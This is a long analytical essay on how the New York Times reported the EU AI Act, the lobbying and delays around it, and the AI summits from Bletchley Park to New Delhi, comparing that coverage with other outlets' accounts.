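# The New York Times on international AI regulation and the AI safety summits

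## The law, the summits and the reporters

The New York Times has reported on two of the main attempts to govern artificial intelligence across national borders. One is the European Union's A.I. Act, which was proposed in 2021 and took effect in 2024. The other is a series of government summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. The law binds companies and carries fines, while the summits produce statements that governments endorse voluntarily. Few readers of a general newspaper have firsthand knowledge of either, so much of their understanding depends on what reporters explain, whom they quote and what they put first.

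### How the A.I. Act works

In the EU, the European Commission (the executive) proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the governments of the member states amend and pass them. Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for the Parliament's research service, called the AI Act the first binding horizontal regulation of AI in the world. "Horizontal" means that one set of rules covers every sector, instead of separate rules for banks, hospitals and so on. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a company that puts an AI system on the EU market must comply wherever its offices are. Systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, and so is research done before a product's release.

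The Act classifies AI mostly by its use, and less by its technique. For example, it treats three uses of facial recognition differently, even though the underlying software could be much the same. A phone that checks its owner's face before unlocking falls outside the rules. Police need authorisation to search stored footage for a suspect. They mostly may not scan a crowd live in a public square, although member states can allow it for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

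The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the bulk scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, which covers apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent, was added in 2026.

High-risk uses are the tier below the bans. They are legal but carry heavy duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is on a list covering eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. Hiring is on the list, so a company that develops software to rank job applicants must meet several requirements before selling it to a bank, for example. It must assess the software's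 risks, check the quality of the data behind it, make sure that it logs its activity and that a person can oversee it, and document all of this. The software must then pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the rules, which an outside body has to carry out for some products. The developer must also enter it in a public EU database. The bank must follow the instructions, put someone in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the software. A rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation if the decision has legal effects.

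None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A 2024 article that gives an earlier date was therefore not wrong when it appeared.

At the second-lowest level, chatbots must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, and certain generated content, especially deepfakes, needs a visible label. The lowest level covers spam filters, AI in video games and most other systems now in use in the EU, and it adds no new duties.

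Sorting by intended use does not work well for a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model, such as those behind chatbots, that can do many different tasks and is not built for one use. The same model might draft a poem in the morning and screen job applications in the afternoon, and its developer cannot know in advance which. The Act handles these models separately, with duties that attach to the model itself. Developers must keep technical documentation, pass information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the material they trained it on. (Open-source models escape some of the documentation.)

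The Act sets further rules for the most advanced models, which it treats as possible sources of "systemic risk". The European Commission's examples are models that could enable biological or chemical attacks or large cyberattacks, or that could escape human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can change this threshold, exempt a model above it at the developer's request, or designate a model below it. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections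 and impose fines.

The Act applies to face scans and hiring software, and also to the models behind chatbots. A short article can easily cover one half and leave readers unaware of the other.

### The dates

- **April 2021:** The Commission proposes the A.I. Act.
- **November 2023:** The British government convenes the first summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **8 December 2023:** Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reach a political deal on the Act.
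- **13 March 2024:** The Parliament votes for the Act.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and Britain convene the second summit, in Seoul.
- **February 2025:** France convenes the third, in Paris, with India as co-chair.
- **February 2026:** India convenes the fourth, in New Delhi.

The legislative steps are easy to confuse, and news reports use words such as "agree", "pass" and "adopt" for several of them. A headline saying that Europe "has" an AI law could be defensible, premature or late, depending on which step the writer meant. The December 2023 deal settled the politics but was not yet law. The member states still had to approve the Act after the Parliament's vote, and a later edition of Madiega's briefing dates the signing to June 2024. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act*, an explainer for the public, gives the same month for the law's adoption. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

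The summits began with frontier AI, a narrower subject than the Act's. The term meant the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which is roughly what the Act's systemic-risk tier covers. The summits also have no legislature, and none of their statements binds the governments that endorse it, from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union issued on 1 November 2023, to the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the New Delhi statement a nonbinding agreement, endorsed by both the United States and China, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Summits are awkward to report because often the main news is that certain governments endorsed the same statement, and a reporter has to decide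 how much that matters.

### The journalists

Two Times journalists recur in the accounts of this coverage. Adam Satariano reports on technology from London. *NY Times hires Bloomberg's Satariano to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2018) reproduces the announcement Adrienne Carter, then the paper's deputy business editor, made when she hired him in March 2018. He had spent 11 years at Bloomberg, first in San Francisco and from 2016 in London. Three years before the European Commission proposed the A.I. Act, Carter wrote that Europe was "setting the regulatory pace in crimping the power of big tech companies" and that other countries were looking to it as a model. Her note gives her view of the assignment and doesn't show how Satariano wrote individual articles.

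His role seems to have shifted somewhat towards politics since then. Air Street Press' *Adam Satariano (New York Times) to speak at RAAIS 2025*, a profile ahead of a London conference in June 2025, described him as a London-based technology correspondent who mainly covers the intersection of technology and world affairs. An undated biography, *Adam Satariano*, on the legal-affairs site Lawfare gives his focus as digital policy.

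Kevin Roose, the other, no longer works at the Times. He had been a technology columnist there since 2017 and co-hosted its podcast Hard Fork with Casey Newton. Many readers know him for a conversation in February 2023 in which Microsoft's chatbot told him to leave his wife. *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026) reported in June 2026 that he would leave in August, and *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026) reported his next post in late September. His website now lists him as a contributing writer at The Atlantic and co-host, again with Newton, of the podcast Machine Gods.

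The two men did different kinds of work, and it would be unfair to hold them to one standard. A news reporter describes what happened and who said what, and keeps personal opinion out. Readers can fairly ask whether the facts are right, whether the people quoted were in a position to know, and whether the article omits something that would change the picture. In an analysis, a reporter who knows the subject also explains why something happened or what may follow, and readers can ask whether the evidence supports that interpretation. A column is an argument under its author's name. Roose's website, for example, lists a piece on why he thinks people should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Taking a side is a serious fault in a news report but not in a column, though a columnist still has to get the facts right and deal honestly with the other side's best case.

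### Frames and how researchers count them

Bias in news reports usually lies in the framing and seldom in false statements. A frame is the angle a report takes, which makes some causes, actors and remedies stand out over others. To take an invented example, if the EU had just required developers to test their most powerful models before release, one newspaper might run the headline "Europe Orders Safety Tests for Powerful A.I." and another "Europe's A.I. Testing Rule Could Leave Its Start-Ups Behind". Both could be accurate. The first presents the models as the danger and the regulator as responding to it, without mentioning start-ups. The second leaves out safety and presents the rule as the danger, entrepreneurs as the people at risk and a lighter rule as the natural remedy.

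A critic can usually find one article that fits a complaint about framing. To learn whether the frame is typical, researchers use content analysis, which means coding a defined set of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. They first choose the articles, for instance everything a newspaper published in a given year that contains the words "artificial intelligence". Then they write the rules. For example, they might code an article as "safety" if its headline and opening present AI as a hazard to the public, and as "competition" if they present it as a contest between companies or countries. Two people then code some of the same articles independently. If they often disagree, the rules are too vague and need rewriting before the totals mean much.

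The same method works for the people in the articles. A sourcing share is the percentage of people quoted or mentioned in a set of articles who come from a given sector. If a set quotes 40 people and 22 of them work for technology companies, the industry's sourcing share is 55%. The count doesn't show whether that is too high. An article about a company's new product will naturally quote the company, and an article may quote someone in order to rebut them. Results also depend on which articles are in the set. A keyword search returns columns as well as news reports unless the rules separate them, and a columnist with strong views can then shift the totals for the whole paper.

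### Second-hand evidence

This reference relies on other people's accounts of the Times's articles because its author could not consult the articles themselves. That rules out some judgements. A critic who quotes two sentences from an article has chosen them for a purpose, and the surrounding paragraphs may have softened or contradicted them. Claims of omission are even harder to judge, since only someone who has read the whole article can say that it leaves out a fact. The articles that attract comment are also unlikely to be typical, because a contested article is more likely to draw responses than a routine report on a committee vote. Content analyses avoid part of this problem because they cover a whole set of articles, but they report mostly categories and totals rather than the wording of individual articles.

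Accounts can differ even on simple facts, such as how many countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed it. Fortune's combined total of 88 countries and organisations agrees with that, though a hurried reader could repeat it as 88 countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), last updated five days after the summit closed, counted 89 countries and the EU. Late endorsements may explain the difference. A number or phrase taken from someone else's summary of a Times article can be wrong in similar ways, and is safest where two independent accounts agree on it.

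## How the Times reported the A.I. Act and the lobbying over it

### The December 2023 deal

Negotiators reached the political deal on the A.I. Act shortly before midnight on 8 December 2023, and Adam Satariano reported it for the Times. ETCentric's *EU Makes Provisional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, an item in a trade newsletter from the University of Southern California, quotes three passages from the Times report. The Times called the Act "a new global benchmark" for countries that want the benefits of AI but worry about lost jobs, misinformation and national security. It reported that makers of the largest general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, would face new transparency requirements, and that chatbots and software for making deepfakes would have to make clear that AI had generated what people were seeing.

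The third passage matches the law. The second doesn't clearly separate two sets of duties that the Associated Press distinguished in its report, which Connecticut Public republished as *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules*. According to the A.P. report, every company that builds a foundation model (then the common term for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) would have basic documentation and disclosure duties, and only those building the most advanced models would have further duties on systemic risk. Someone who read only the Times sentence might conclude that smaller developers had no duties and that the largest had only to disclose information. Satariano may have explained the difference elsewhere in the article.

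Mistakes like this were common that weekend. ETCentric also quotes Bloomberg's report, which gives the threshold for the strictest rules as 10 trillion trillion operations per second. In the Act, that number is the total operations used to train a model, not a speed, and no computer runs anywhere near that fast.

The "global benchmark" passage is more a forecast than a fact, since no other country had copied the Act by December 2023. The AP was more careful, attributing the same idea to Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor who studies the EU's influence on other countries' rules. She expected other governments to copy many of the law's provisions, but not all.

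In the AP's report, Daniel Friedlaender of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby, said that crucial details were still missing, and Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now said that huge flaws would remain. Three days after the deal, Meyer (2023) devoted most of a Fortune newsletter, *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, to such complaints. He quoted the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and noted that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple help fund it. He also quoted the consumer group BEUC, which said the Act left virtual assistants "basically unregulated", and European Digital Rights, which objected to the exceptions for live facial recognition.

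The Act lets developers argue that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a high risk. The CCIA welcomed this provision, according to Meyer, while the AP reported that rights groups saw it as a loophole. Readers need both reactions to understand what the negotiators traded. The passages that ETCentric took from the Times include no critics from either side, but a newsletter summarising a law will naturally pick the sentences that describe it.

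### What companies and governments asked for

The hardest question about general-purpose models was whether the duties should fall on the company that builds a model or the companies that use it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used meeting registers and documents from freedom of information requests to trace the argument. Microsoft told the European Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on the risk of applications, not on the technology. OpenAI had made the same case shortly before it released ChatGPT. Under that approach, a bank that used a chatbot to rank job applicants would have had to comply with the rules, while the chatbot's developer would have had few duties.

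In the same month, the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of the Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month in the group's data. The Parliament then settled on a milder plan, which set separate obligations for foundation models without treating them all as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this retreat to the lobbying. The timing fits, but the first plan also faced ordinary political opposition. Axel Voss, a conservative member, argued that it would label many harmless activities as high-risk.

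According to the group's figures, industry and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, up to 12 October. Senior Commission officials held 97, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. These counts show whose arguments officials heard most often in registered meetings, but they leave out informal contact and can't show that anyone changed their mind.

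OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the A.I. Act, and later withdrew the threat. About 150 European companies also objected, signing an open letter that warned of disproportionate costs and a widening productivity gap with the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser to the French start-up Mistral AI, helped initiate the letter. He wrote that the Parliament's provisions would in practice ban European language models.

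Some national governments supported these arguments. Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy sought late changes to water down parts of the bill, and that the Parliament strongly resisted. The AP said France led the opposition and wanted self-regulation to help home-grown companies compete with large American rivals. In late November the Commission offered a compromise, which Fortune (2023) called "weak sauce" compared with the Parliament's version. The compromise avoided the words "foundation models" and required makers of especially powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring.

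The deal went further than that compromise. The table sets the main requests beside the outcome.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on uses, not on models | OpenAI, Microsoft | Duties attach to the model itself |
| Rely on self-regulation | France | Binding duties with fines, plus a voluntary code on how to meet them |
| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Developers must publish a summary of all training material |
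| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Chatbots must also identify themselves |
| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Microsoft | The deal asked for energy efficiency, for the most advanced models |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Developers evaluate their own models, and the AI Office can do so too |

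The companies lost the main argument but did better on some of the details. In November, before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory prematurely concluded that big technology companies had largely succeeded in keeping much-needed requirements for foundation models out of the law. After the deal, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter item *Progress on the EU AI Act* noted that rules for these models had survived lobbying by start-ups. But the high-risk label that Benifei and Tudorache first proposed was never restored.

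### The frame of governments falling behind

Also in December 2023, the Times published "How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms". The headline frames regulation as a contest of speed that governments are losing. The article may have qualified that claim, but it can be tested against the history of the A.I. Act.

The best support for this is the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which used the word "chatbot" only once in 108 pages, Coulter and Mukherjee of Reuters reported in 2023. In February 2023, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) was still not prominent in lawmakers' plans, but by mid-April they were racing to revise them. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a study of policy in the EU, China and the United States, likewise concluded that ChatGPT had caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the law.

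Other outlets had told the story this way months before the Times did. Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* described rule-makers starting over. In March, Meyer (2023) called the pace of AI regulation "inappropriately slow" in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*.

ChatGPT surprised legislators less than these accounts suggest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Parliament was already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, months before the chatbot's release. In late 2022 the member states proposed applying some high-risk requirements to such systems, but left the difficult decisions for the Commission to make later.

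European negotiators then closed much of the gap quickly, agreeing on binding duties for the models behind ChatGPT about a year after it appeared. The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* gave an almost opposite account of the same events, in which Europe was behind in the technology but ahead in the law, after what it called one of the most diligent lawmaking processes ever. On this evidence, the Times's headline fitted the United States better. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI outsmart Europe's bid to regulate it?* noted that President Biden had ordered safety tests for the most powerful systems but that Congress still seemed far from agreeing on a law.

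*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a study of the risks the Act covers, judged the added rules necessary but "a patchy solution", because the original proposal had depended on each system's intended purpose. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that the Act's language already looked outdated in places, such as where it applies to "models" rather than to AI systems in general, but credited the EU for including mechanisms that let officials update the rules.

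Some critics thought the lawmakers had moved too fast. Two weeks before the deal, CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, objected to writing new provisions during the closing negotiations, when there was no time left for evidence or public participation. The Commission's original assessment of the law's effects had not considered these provisions. The CCIA complained afterwards that negotiators had chosen a quick deal over future-proof legislation, though its members also stood to gain from delay.

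Describing regulation as a race makes this criticism hard to accommodate, because it implies that faster is better. It also draws attention away from the lobbying by suggesting that governments only need to act faster, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence raises the question of whom they listened to.

### The code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models broadly, and a code of practice sets out how companies can meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The Commission had planned to publish the code in May 2025 but received the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

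The Times reported on the code that day. ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance* quotes the Times as saying the code gave "some of the first concrete details" of how regulators planned to enforce the Act. The Times also reported that the rules would take effect on 2 August 2025 and that regulators could not impose penalties until August 2026. Both dates were right for new models, but IDPC's notice adds that enforcement for models already on the market would start a year later.

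The technology site Slashdot summarised the same Times report under the title *New EU Regulations Require Transparency, Copyright Protection From Powerful AI Systems* (2025). That title wrongly describes a voluntary code as a regulation. The binding duties come from the Act, and companies can sign the code to show that they intend to comply. Many commenters on the site argued about whether the EU could force foreign companies to obey, which is a question more about the Act than the code. The summary does not show whether the confusion began with the Times or with Slashdot.

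The only critic Slashdot quoted from the Times was CCIA Europe, which told the paper that the code placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers. The quotation is probably accurate, because ETCentric lists a statement that the association published the same day with the same phrase in its title. In March, a coalition of publishers, journalists, and film and music organisations had also attacked an earlier draft, as Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*. An article that quoted only the industry would make the code look stricter than many of its intended beneficiaries thought it was.

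In 2025 the Times also published an opinion article by Bradford arguing that the Act was strong. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trump vs Global Regulation* summarised it under the heading that EU rules could constrain President Trump's deregulatory agenda. That view is almost the opposite of the 2023 headline, although one guest essay is weak evidence of how the paper's reporters saw the matter.

### The Digital Omnibus

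The campaign to delay the Act was well under way when the code appeared. ETCentric reported that European companies including ASML, Airbus and Mistral AI signed an open letter in July 2025 asking for a two-year pause. The Swedish prime minister had already called for a pause in the parts not yet in force, and Germany then voiced concern about the Act's effect on European AI. The Commission at first resisted a delay. That month, the law firm King & Spalding told clients in *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025) that there would be no pause.

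By November the position had changed, and Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, expected a proposal to delay key parts of the law by a year. Talks on this amendment, the Digital Omnibus, broke down at one point in 2026. The newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* reported that civil society groups had complained that the Commission tested its plans mainly with a small group drawn largely from industry. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed high-risk uses would have applied. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and the duties for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

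The delay supports the Times's headline less than it first seems to, because it applied to the older part of the law, the rules for uses such as hiring and education, which the Commission drafted in 2021. The rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added in a hurry after ChatGPT's release, stayed in force. If technology had simply outrun the law, the newer rules would have been the more obvious ones to postpone.

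Pressure from business explains the pattern better. The Irish Examiner reported that the simplification drive followed complaints from companies that red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals, and that critics accused the EU of giving in to big technology companies. The Commission also had an administrative reason, since the technical standards that companies were to use to show compliance were not ready. The EU had therefore fallen behind in its own preparations, but this had little to do with the speed of AI.

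The headline's conclusion holds up better in 2026 than it did in 2023, because people rejected by hiring software must wait until at least December 2027 for the Act's protections. The idea of a race explains less, because European governments had written those protections and then chose to postpone them.

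## How the Times reported the summits from Bletchley Park to Paris

The summits produced mostly declarations of intent, so a reporter's choice of which sentence to quote, or which missing signature to mention, can shape the story considerably. Other writers' accounts of the Times's coverage are fullest for the Paris summit, where they describe a news dispatch and a column by Kevin Roose.

### Bletchley Park

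The governments at Bletchley Park agreed on a description of the risks and on further meetings. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as dangers, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology.

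The signatories promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies while accepting that national approaches might differ, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" to test them, but the declaration did not require any company to submit a model to anyone. On the second day, according to TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit*, governments and leading AI companies agreed on a more practical step, a plan for testing advanced models with governments involved before and after release.

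Reactions to the declaration were cool. Fortune (2023) described it as mostly a good snapshot of what the signatories understood about AI at the time. Robert Trager of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative said, in comments published on the first day, that the governments seemed to have agreed on principles without a roadmap for cooperation (University of Oxford, 2023). Some reports overstated the declaration. TechRepublic, for example, wrote that it "commits" 28 countries to managing AI risks jointly, but the countries only "resolve" to work together.

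The phrase about catastrophic harm comes from the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". Later, the governments recommend considering a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and list bias, privacy and transparency among the problems to address. A news report that led with catastrophe would have been accurate and defensible, since the danger from frontier AI was the reason for the meeting, but its readers might not have realized how much of the declaration concerned other things.

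The Institute for Government, a British think tank, noted how optimistic the coverage was and judged that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak could point to a summit that had achieved its narrow aims. It was less impressed by his interview with Elon Musk on Musk's social media platform, in which Sunak let predictions about the end of work go unchallenged. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the interview a representative conclusion to the summit because both put long-term risks first.

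None of these accounts describes what the Times reported from Bletchley Park, so they give no basis for judging its choice between the two stories. The catastrophe phrase became a common shorthand for the summit. Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit* used it to sum up the 2023 agreement and show how far governments had moved by February 2025. The contrast with Paris is real, but the shorthand exaggerates it by leaving out the opportunities that governments were already praising in 2023.

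### Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific promises, and they came from companies. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would check whether a model had reached them.

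For example, a company might decide that none of its models should be able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It would test each new model for that ability and add safeguards where needed. If the safeguards could not bring the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. Each company set its own thresholds, though, and the commitments were voluntary.

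Newsday (2024) carried an Associated Press report that world leaders had also agreed to build a network of publicly backed safety institutes to advance research and testing.

Semafor took the attendance at Seoul, much lower than at Bletchley Park, as a sign of diminishing interest in safety. That inference is shaky because Seoul was, according to the AP, a "mini-summit" at which the leaders met by video. Seoul also competed for news coverage with the A.I. Act, which, as Semafor noted, ministers from the EU's member states approved the same day.

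A search found no accounts by other writers of the Times's Seoul coverage, but the paper may still have reported on the meeting. Writers tend to cite another outlet when it has an exclusive or an opinion worth disputing, and a public pledge by 16 companies gives little opportunity for either.

The pledge had a deadline, so reporters could check whether companies had met it. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Wildeford (2025) welcomed new safety commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI in the run-up to Paris, but he could not find the framework Mistral had promised and said nobody seemed to care. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, was pleasantly surprised by Microsoft's framework but thought Meta's showed disdain for the whole exercise. xAI had marked every page of its framework as a draft. A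 report from Paris on which companies had kept their word would have been useful, but the week's politics made a more dramatic story.

### Paris

The organisers had renamed the AI Safety Summit the AI Action Summit. On 11 February 2025, the second day, Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He spoke about opportunity and warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the AP, in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, that he also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

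The Paris summit's final statement promised AI that would be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and covered sustainability, gender equality and linguistic diversity. It did not repeat the Bletchley warnings about misuse and control. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Governments had commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a 298-page review of the evidence, at Bletchley Park, but the Paris organisers left it to a side event.

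The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vance thought governments were regulating too much. A spokesman for the British prime minister said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, and he insisted that the decision had nothing to do with the United States. Princeton CITP's *Paris AI Action Summit 2025* (2025), a collection of comments from a university technology-policy centre, nevertheless attributed both refusals to worries about European regulation. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* is more convincing because it separates the two countries' reasons and quotes the British one.

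Sources also disagree on how many signed the Paris statement. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, which fits the AP's "more than 60 nations". Princeton CITP called it a 100-nation statement, perhaps because people from more than 100 countries attended. Reports that named only the United States and Britain as refusing to sign missed a wider loss of support. Wildeford noticed that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the Paris statement. In total, six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley did not sign in Paris.

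### The Times on Europe's own turn

Tech Brew, citing a Times dispatch, reported that European leaders, like Vance, wanted lighter rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, vowed to "cut red tape", and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for a lighter regulatory touch.

Other reports support this. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis by a digital policy research group, quoted Macron as saying that Europe would "simplify" its approach and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The AP also reported von der Leyen's promise, but still organised its article around a contrast between a hands-off United States and a Europe that was "tightening the reins".

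Judging by later events, the Times's emphasis was the better guide. Zvi noted that the EU was already withdrawing a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI, and in 2026 the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Readers who knew only the contrast between a strict Europe and a permissive United States would have found that delay harder to understand.

Tech Brew's one-sentence summary is too short to show how the Times balanced its report. In the AP's fuller account, von der Leyen also said that AI "has to be safe" and needed people's confidence. Macron called for global rules and presented Europe as a "third way" between the United States and China. Leaving out those remarks makes the two leaders seem closer to Vance's position than they were.

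The shift from danger to opportunity was also the main theme in other outlets. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the biggest risk could be missing out. According to DFRLab, politicians had changed their priorities, and the new Trump administration had already rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety. Because several outlets used the same frame and the events fit it, the frame is weak evidence about any one newspaper. The change also reached beyond the summits. Lawfare found that a G7 statement on AI and prosperity raised concerns about power grids and about countries missing out on the technology, but left out deepfake fraud and biological threats.

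### Roose's column and the replies to it

Roose made his argument in a column on 10 February, the day before Vance spoke and before the refusals to sign. His main claim, as Wildeford quotes it, was that policymakers did not understand "how soon powerful A.I. systems could arrive" or how much disruption might follow. He wrote that it was "like watching policymakers on horseback, struggling to install seatbelts on a passing Lamborghini," a comparison that almost every reply repeated.

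People who quoted Roose's image disagreed about whom it described. Princeton CITP introduced it as a remark about EU regulators trying to keep up. Wildeford applied it to policymakers in general and wrote that Roose was right. Zvi read the column as Roose noticing that the people in Paris cared nothing about the risk of human extinction, though the line he quoted doesn't mention extinction. Of the three, only Zvi kept Roose's qualification that it felt this way "at times".

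Mihir Kshirsagar, who leads the Princeton centre's technology policy clinic, called the analogy "deeply unhelpful". In his view, it suggests that every new technology needs new rules, when AI may only need the rules that apply to all technology. For instance, a law that forbids employers to reject applicants because of their ethnicity should still apply when they use software to do it. Officials can enforce such a law without first catching up with the latest model.

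This is a good objection to the image, which leaves out laws that already cover the car. It is weaker against Roose's main claim. Kshirsagar was arguing against the idea that society should give up on regulating technology because officials write rules too slowly, and he raised it only as a possible reading of Roose. The lines that others quote from the column do not go that far. Existing rules are also a weaker answer to the dangers that worried Roose's supporters. A ban on discrimination does not help with a model that evades human control, and the EU wrote new duties for the most advanced models to address risks of this kind.

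Transformer offered facts in support of Roose's position. While officials in Paris celebrated French start-ups, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was warning that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, could arrive within five years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected human-level AI by 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Transformer argued that governments should have treated the matter as urgent, because these predictions came from the people building the systems, who also admitted that they had not worked out how to make the systems safe.

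One reply is that company heads benefit from making their products sound powerful, but they don't obviously benefit from admitting that the products might be unsafe. A government also doesn't have to believe a forecast to prepare for it, especially when being wrong would do so much harm.

But Roose's description of policymakers was too broad. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told Stanford HAI, a university research institute, that global leaders were obviously "recognizing this AI moment". France announced more than €109 billion of investment at the summit, which suggests that Macron thought AI was important. At least one official was also worried about the dangers. The AP quoted Pierre Vandier, the NATO admiral in charge of modernising the alliance, as saying at or around the summit that without ways to control AI "we will lose control of everything". Roose's claim is easier to defend if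 he meant only that leaders treated AI as a large industry to win and gave little thought to what it might do within a few years.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, disagreed entirely with Roose's side. Writing for Tech Policy Press, a site on technology and democracy, he argued that the summit's lasting result was the chance to remove existential risk, the idea that AI might escape control and end humanity, from policy for good. He considered this more important than the supposed triumph of innovation over regulation, which had received most of the media coverage. He thought existential fears were far-fetched and distracted from urgent dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Soon after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which he took as a sign of the right priorities.

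MacCarthy's distinction is somewhat useful, since "AI safety" had become a label for very different worries. His praise for Paris is harder to accept, because the statement he wanted the United States and Britain to sign omitted not only loss of control but also weapons and cyberattacks, the dangers he considered real. Britain said it refused partly because the statement neglected national security.

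### From New Delhi to the United Nations

A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration was nonbinding, so Washington could endorse it without accepting any rule, and the endorsement did not necessarily mean it had changed its mind since Paris.

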